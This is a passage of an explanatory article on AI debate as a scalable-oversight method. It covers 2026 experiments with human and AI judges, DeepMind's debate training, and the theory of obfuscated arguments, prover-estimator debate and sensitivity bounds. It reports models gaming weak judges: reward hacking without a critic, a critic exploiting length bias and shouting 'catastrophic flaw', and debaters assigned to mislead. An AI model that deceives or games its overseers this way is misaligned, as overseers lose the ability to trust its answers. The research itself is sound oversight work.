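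In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested a simpler kind of debate on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model, the proposer, gave an answer and argued for it. A second, the critic, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The researchers scored the judge on how well it recognised both right and wrong answers. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points compared with consultancy for three of the five pairs of debater and judge models. For the other two pairs, the score changed by 1.4 and −0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

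Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal rewrote in June 2026 to add mathematics problems, describes the requirement as a minimum level of ability in the judge. According to the original paper, five pairs are too few to establish a general law.

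This requirement suggests why obfuscated arguments would be a problem. A critic who knows that an answer is wrong but can't find the mistake gives the judge nothing specific to check. In programming, a critic can avoid this problem by showing that a program fails on a certain input, without finding the faulty line. In an argument about physics, the debaters may have no equivalent test.

The models also had little incentive to create obfuscated arguments on purpose. The proposer chose its own answer, the critic could agree, and neither had to defend a position it had judged false. But a proposer can obfuscate by accident. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a programmer who puts all the code for a task into one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure that the function contains bugs without knowing where they are, and the programmer may not know either.

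In Elasky and colleagues' 2026 experiment, removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and the critic's first statement provided almost all of the benefit. The later rounds of OpenAI's debates were meant to narrow the dispute to a claim the judge could decide. The proposer and critic in the 2026 experiment weren't following rules that required this narrowing, so the result doesn't show that it is useless.

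### People as judges in 2026

Carro and colleagues used people as judges in five experiments with 507 participants. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. One topic was supersonic aircraft, and a judge might have to decide whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements, in three turns of up to 100 words. About half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

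Before reading a debate, 41.3% of judges (38 of 92) chose the true statement, and afterwards 57.6% (53 of 92) did, a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.028). In the consultancy experiment, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate judges had started about ten points lower, so they had more room to improve, and the two groups ended only about nine points apart.

This is still well below the 90% that Barnes and Christiano's team had wanted. Combining several judges' votes and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy to 65.3%. Among individual verdicts after debate, those given with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but they made up little more than a quarter of the total. Debate gave these judges useful information, but a developer who relied on their verdicts would often reward the wrong answer.

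The debaters had little opportunity to build obfuscated arguments. Each could write at most 300 words, and Carro and colleagues say the difficulty came from specialised facts rather than long chains of reasoning. They assigned one model the false statement, which meant instructing it to mislead, but didn't train it to mislead better. They also note that their results describe average debates, not the worst a determined opponent might produce.

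Results with AI judges were less consistent. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a change that wasn't quite statistically significant. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. The first two models had little room to improve because they probably already knew many of the facts.

Carro and colleagues also had AI judges discuss their verdicts after the debate. In panels of three copies of the same model, a judge that alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge that alone had the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. The researchers suggest that this could challenge the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. However, the pattern reversed in panels of different models, and these were discussions between judges rather than contests between debaters.

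### Training debaters to win

None of the experiments described so far shows what happens when debaters learn from thousands of wins and losses, as Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. An early attempt at such training failed to make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the first success, again using questions about a text. The debaters had to defend a wrong answer half the time, so training gave them an incentive to deceive. But as in the earlier reading experiments, an honest debater could often answer a false claim with evidence from the text.

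In 2026, two teams used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, to train debaters on mathematics problems with a weaker AI model as judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) presents one team's work and describes the other's, by Wells and colleagues. In Wells's experiment, solutions became more accurate during training, but the critic learned to persuade the judge with spurious objections. Wells's team used fairly easy problems, most of which its model could solve from the start. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this is why the team limited how long the model could reason.

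Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used harder problems, similar to those in a US mathematics competition. One copy of a model, Alice, wrote a solution, and another, Bob, argued that it was wrong. A weaker model, acting as judge, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, she received 0.75 points and Bob 0.25. For comparison, the researchers also trained Alice without Bob, so that the judge saw only her solution.

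Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts gave a peak of 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the two-point gain in peak accuracy. When developers don't know the right answers, they can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can't stop training at that point.

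This result depended on limiting Bob's critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that even with the limit, Bob used bold text and capital letters and insisted that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic flaw. They worry that the limit may keep Bob from explaining a subtle mistake properly.

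Alice, by contrast, had no word limit on her solution and earned points whenever the judge accepted it, so she had an opportunity and an incentive to write a long, wrong solution whose flaw Bob couldn't find. But competition problems usually have solutions short enough for a strong model to check in full, and Bob could reason privately at any length before writing his critique. The main measurements, Alice's accuracy and how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, also don't distinguish an obfuscated argument from any other mistake that fools the judge.

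The DeepMind team also judges success differently from OpenAI. Brown-Cohen and Kenton mostly don't mind if Bob lies, because after training they keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. By that standard, a critic who attacks correct solutions can still be useful if the pressure makes Alice more accurate. But it isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from training the critic. Kenton and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment, by Gould and colleagues, that imitated training by generating many responses and keeping the best. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic as well added little.

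In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on a debate game based on the newer prover–estimator rules. They used long reasoning tasks with checkable answers and designed the rewards to match the theory's assumptions, but they still report that the incentives were misaligned.

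## Do newer debate rules solve the problem?

Researchers judge debate rules by two guarantees: completeness, which means that an honest debater can win with a true answer, and soundness, which means that a dishonest debater can't win with a false one. In the debate about the primes up to 16, the rules were complete because if Alice truthfully said six, all her smaller counts were right and Bob had nothing to attack. They were sound because if she said seven, Bob could lead her to the claim that 15 is prime.

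A judge could easily achieve soundness without completeness by rejecting every long argument. Such a judge would never accept an obfuscated argument, but would also reject the correct long argument about the icebergs. The rules researchers have proposed since 2023 are meant to provide both guarantees for debaters with limited computing power.

### Writing the whole argument out

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published rules called doubly-efficient debate. In the simplest version, Alice writes out her entire argument in steps a person could check. Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. The honest side needs little more computing power than solving the problem directly would take, and it can win even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

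Obfuscation isn't a threat here because Bob can read every step. But someone has to write out every step, which limits the method to a narrower class of problems. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system may solve a problem with shortcuts it learned in training, while a version of the solution that people could check might be as long as all its training data. If Alice instead expands only the steps that Bob disputes, the debate can cover much longer arguments, but Bob may again not know which step to dispute.

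The same post explores letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the questions she claims to have answered. In the factoring example, Bob could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in some interval. If she wrongly says it has none, he can show the judge the factor. This requires Bob to make test questions that Alice can't tell apart from the real ones. The post gives a problem from cryptography for which making such questions is infeasible, and its writers didn't know how to make the rules work in general.

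### Prover-estimator debate

In June 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, in which Bob only estimates how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw in her argument. Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins.

In the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected in July 2026, a debate goes as follows:

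1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is "yes". Alice gets a small starting reward, which is larger on average the more probability Bob gives to her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims. He can say how they are connected, for instance that exactly one of them is false.
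4. The rules compare Bob's first probability with what his new ones imply about the same claim. If the new figure differs in the direction Alice predicted, she gains points in proportion to the difference, and Bob loses as many. If it differs in the other direction, she loses points to him. If she said "about right", neither gains anything.
5. Alice chooses a sub-claim for the next round, where more points are at stake.
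6. In the last round, a person judges the claim, and the rules compare Bob's probability with that judgment.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with an argument that works only if all ten of its sub-claims are true. One is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob says that the main claim is certainly false and that exactly one sub-claim is false, with equal chances for each. He therefore gives each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true, which is correct given what the debaters know. His answers are consistent, so Alice can't gain anything from comparing them.

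Alice now has to choose a sub-claim and say how Bob is wrong about it. If she picks one that Bob rated 90% likely to be true, a person might judge it next, with one point at stake. If she says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 points when the sub-claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. When Bob's 90% is accurate, her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and it is also zero if she says that 90% is too high. She has already missed the starting reward because Bob gave her answer no chance of being right, so she would have done better to answer the original question truthfully.

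If Alice knew which sub-claim was false, she could gain an advantage by choosing one she knew to be true. The theory therefore assumes that the debaters have similar abilities. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, a reader asked what happens when Alice can find the flaw and Bob can't. Irving replied that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against, so the method needs some guarantee that Bob knows what Alice knows.

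For the general case, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can produce probabilities that Alice can't, on average, tell apart from the truth. The proof starts with Bob treating every combination of answers as equally likely, and corrects him whenever Alice can exploit his mistakes. After a limited number of corrections, she can gain at most a tiny amount.

But the corrections require knowing the true answers, and finding those could take exponential time. The proof therefore shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but nobody could find it by following the steps of the proof. Developers would have to hope that Bob learns it in training. Bob's work also grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims in a round, because he has to consider every combination of true and false. Ten sub-claims have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion.

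Guan and Hou tried to train small language models under these rules, starting with one that had about a billion parameters. They updated Bob in every round of training and Alice in every fifth, because the theory requires Bob to adapt to Alice's current strategy. The models ended up exploiting weaknesses in Bob's estimates or settling into debates that gave no useful information. Guan and Hou argue that the models' size isn't the only cause, but models this small may be unable to do the task well under any rules, so the experiment is weak evidence about what larger models would learn.

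### Why honest arguments have to be stable

Now suppose the main claim and all ten sub-claims are true. A dishonest Bob can give the same answers as before, saying that the main claim is false and that one of the ten sub-claims must be wrong. He is off by 100 percentage points about the main claim but by only 10 about each sub-claim. Each time Alice splits a sub-claim into ten, his error can shrink tenfold, to 1 point in the next round and 0.1 in the one after that.

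Stability limits how fast Bob's error can shrink. An argument is stable if small errors in its sub-claims can't make a large difference to its conclusion. More exactly, it is ρ-stable (rho-stable) if, for any ε, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong when each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with studies of a drug. Suppose 66 of 99 studies show that the drug works, and Alice claims that most of them do. To deny her claim consistently, Bob has to say at least 17 of those 66 studies are flawed. However he spreads his doubts, he must give at least one study a chance of 17 in 66 (about 26%) or more of being flawed. Alice can choose that study for the next round. Here ρ is 66/17, or just under 4, so Bob's error can shrink by a factor of at most about 4 in each round.

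The stakes therefore have to grow each round. If they grow fourfold, Bob gains nothing by splitting his lie into smaller errors. He loses as much for an error of 100 points with 1 point at stake as for an error of 25 points with 4 at stake, or 6.25 points with 16 at stake. With ten sub-claims that must all be true, ρ is 10, so the stakes would have to grow tenfold each round.

Training requires more debates when the increases are larger. If the final stakes are fixed, Alice's starting reward has to be smaller when there are more rounds or when ρ is larger. Her advantage from honesty becomes just as small, and detecting it takes roughly ρᵈ debates, where d is the number of rounds. For five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and 100,000 if ρ is 10.

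The first version of the 2025 paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and are co-authors of the corrected version. The new definition accounts for mistakes that occur together. In the earlier example of three claims that each have a 10% chance of being wrong, a conclusion that needs any two of them is safe about 97% of the time if the mistakes are independent, but only 85% of the time if they always come in pairs.

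### Barnes's reply

Prover-estimator debate is sound even when arguments aren't stable, because Bob can always cast doubt on an argument whose flaw nobody can find, but it is complete only if an honest Alice has a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving described stability as necessary "for usefulness, but not for safety".

Barnes wrote in the comments on their post that she didn't think the new rules solved the examples in her 2020 write-up with Christiano, such as the physics trees. She had always considered obfuscated arguments a completeness problem. She and Christiano had never denied that a judge could be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but they wanted a way to tell such arguments from honest ones that were just as large, so that the honest ones could win.

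Barnes noted that the stability condition, as originally defined, excludes any argument in which errors can add up, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. The corrected definition allows such arguments, but ρ is then as large as the number of steps. She also found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading.

Irving replied that the argument has to be compact as well as stable, and that Alice has to know the right answers to her own sub-claims. Without this last condition, she could use an algebraic trick to turn almost any problem into one with plenty of independent evidence, but she couldn't work out what the evidence showed.

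Barnes hoped for rules that could detect when debaters understand an argument well enough to find a flaw in it. In the RSA-2048 example, the proof that the primality test works depends on every step being right, so it isn't stable. But debaters who know the mathematics can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is true, so they would notice a false one. They have no similarly quick way to find the number's factors. Rules that could distinguish these two cases would let some large, unstable arguments win.

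### Checking a sub-claim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposed simpler rules for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If Bob can show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random for the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges whether Alice is right about the last sub-claim.

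In one example, Alice claims that most of the published papers on a topic support an assumption. Suppose there are 99 papers and she says that 66 of them support it. If her main claim is false, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching her.

If Alice says instead that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single error would leave her with 49 and overturn her claim. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding the error, and picking one at random might give him only a 1 in 50 chance. The new rules let him object to the argument because it is so fragile. He doesn't need to know which papers are the problem in either case, and honest debaters lacked that kind of knowledge in 2020.

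Li and colleagues measure fragility with fractional block sensitivity. They assign each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that every set of sub-claims whose errors would together overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight across all sub-claims that meets this condition. It equals the ρ in the corrected definition of stability.

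With 66 supporting papers, overturning the conclusion takes 17 errors, so each paper can have a weight of 1/17, and the total is about 3.9. With 50, one error is enough, so each paper needs a weight of 1, and the total is 50.

Bob can also use the weights to choose a sub-claim, picking each with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, he then has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a sub-claim that she is wrong about. The same is true in every later round, so over d rounds his chance of catching her is at least 1 in ρᵈ. That can be very small, so the judge has to run the debate many times.

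The table shows what this means for five rounds in which Alice splits every claim the same way. The rows with three sub-claims use the same definition.

| What each claim rests on | Sensitivity (ρ) | Claims at the bottom of the full tree | Average number of debates to catch a lie, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 papers, of which 66 agree and 50 are needed | 3.9 | 9.5 billion | about 880 |
| 99 papers, of which 50 agree and 50 are needed | 50 | 9.5 billion | about 310 million |
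| Three sub-claims, any two of which are enough | 1.5 | 243 | about 8 |
| Three sub-claims, all of which are needed | 3 | 243 | 243 |

In the top row, about 4,000 debates would give a 99% chance of catching a false answer. That is a lot of debates for one question, but far fewer than 9.5 billion checks.

These rules improve on prover-estimator debate in two ways. They guarantee soundness for each question, not only on average over many questions. They also make playing honestly each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in a complicated way. Li and colleagues expect this second change to make training more stable.

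### A limit on better rules

Li and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no other rules can do much better. Their proof treats human judgment as a black box, which means that people can be asked questions but nobody can see how they reach their answers. Under this assumption, any method of checking an argument needs a number of human judgments proportional to ρᵈ to find a flaw reliably, even if the checker can see the whole argument tree and has an honest Bob to help.

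The reason is that a few changed answers can be hard to notice. Suppose ρᵈ is 1,024 and a checker asks 100 questions. For any such checker, some small set of human answers would reverse the conclusion if changed, and the checker has less than a 10% chance of asking about any of them. So more than 90% of the time, the checker sees exactly the same answers whether the conclusion is true or false.

The same problem limits a method that has no second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) have a single AI system prove its answer to a checker that asks a person about only a few of the steps. One of their methods works when changing a small fraction of the human answers wouldn't change the result. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method can efficiently check every computation that relies on a black box. If the result depends on every answer being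 right, the checker has to look at them all.

### Back to the physics trees

Li and colleagues don't discuss OpenAI's physics debates, so the following account of how the new rules would treat arguments of that kind is derived from their definition.

In the 2020 trees, a debater's answer generally depends on several smaller answers all being correct. If a claim needs all q of its sub-claims, an error in any one overturns it, so each must have a weight of at least 1 and the sensitivity is q. Over d rounds, Bob's chance of catching a lie is 1 in qᵈ. The full tree also has qᵈ leaves, so picking sub-claims at random saves no work over checking every leaf.

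Splitting claims into smaller groups doesn't help. In the earlier logic example, each claim rested on only two others, so the sensitivity at each split was 2. But the tree had ten layers, so Bob would still have a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false leaf, the same as if he had guessed under the 2020 rules.

The judge could set a strict limit on sensitivity, below q. Obfuscated arguments would then lose immediately, but so would an honest argument of the same form, such as the long one for the correct answer about the icebergs. With a looser limit, both kinds of argument would pass, and to tell them apart the judge would need about as many debates as there are leaves. The new rules can protect the judge from the physics arguments that troubled OpenAI's team, but they don't let the honest versions win in a reasonable number of debates, which is the completeness problem that Barnes described.

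The lower bound assumes that the only way to learn whether a leaf is true is to ask, so it doesn't prove that the physics debates are hopeless. A physicist who understands flotation may see at once which half of an argument is suspicious. Li and colleagues leave open whether new rules could get past the lower bound by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. Opening the black box is another possibility, but they think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" behind human judgment.

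### How common are stable arguments?

An honest debater needs only one stable argument for an answer, even if most arguments for it are fragile. Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that, under the original definition of stability, such an argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the basic claims. The method is to combine the pieces of evidence by vote. As the table above shows, about 8 debates could replace 243 when any two of three sub-claims are enough.

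It is hard to know whether the evidence is independent, because arguments that look separate may rely on the same principle, as the two arguments about the ice puzzle do. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence could even tell whether they are independent.

Chen and colleagues suggest that many tasks could be made more robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps with occasional mistakes, but it doesn't make a fragile argument stable. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that must all be right, and five people vote on each step. If three people change their votes on the same step, the argument still fails, even though the other 4,997 votes are unchanged. Voting also doesn't help when most people share the same misconception, as they often do about physics puzzles. In the comments on the 2025 post, Irving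 called systematic human bias "a big issue" that could defeat the method even if someone checked every branch of the argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe an optimistic possibility in which the questions that matter fall into two groups. Some need arguments in which every step is exactly right, such as mathematical proofs, and debaters could write these in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Others, as in much of empirical science, rest on a lot of noisy evidence and might have stable arguments.

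OpenAI's physics puzzles don't fit easily into either group. The team chose questions that needed little formal mathematics, so there was often no exact proof for a computer to check. But the arguments still depended on long chains of reasoning, and one confused step about displacement could change the answer. Nobody has measured how many of the questions people would want to ask an AI system are like this. The theory only covers what follows if a stable argument exists, so it can't show how often one does.
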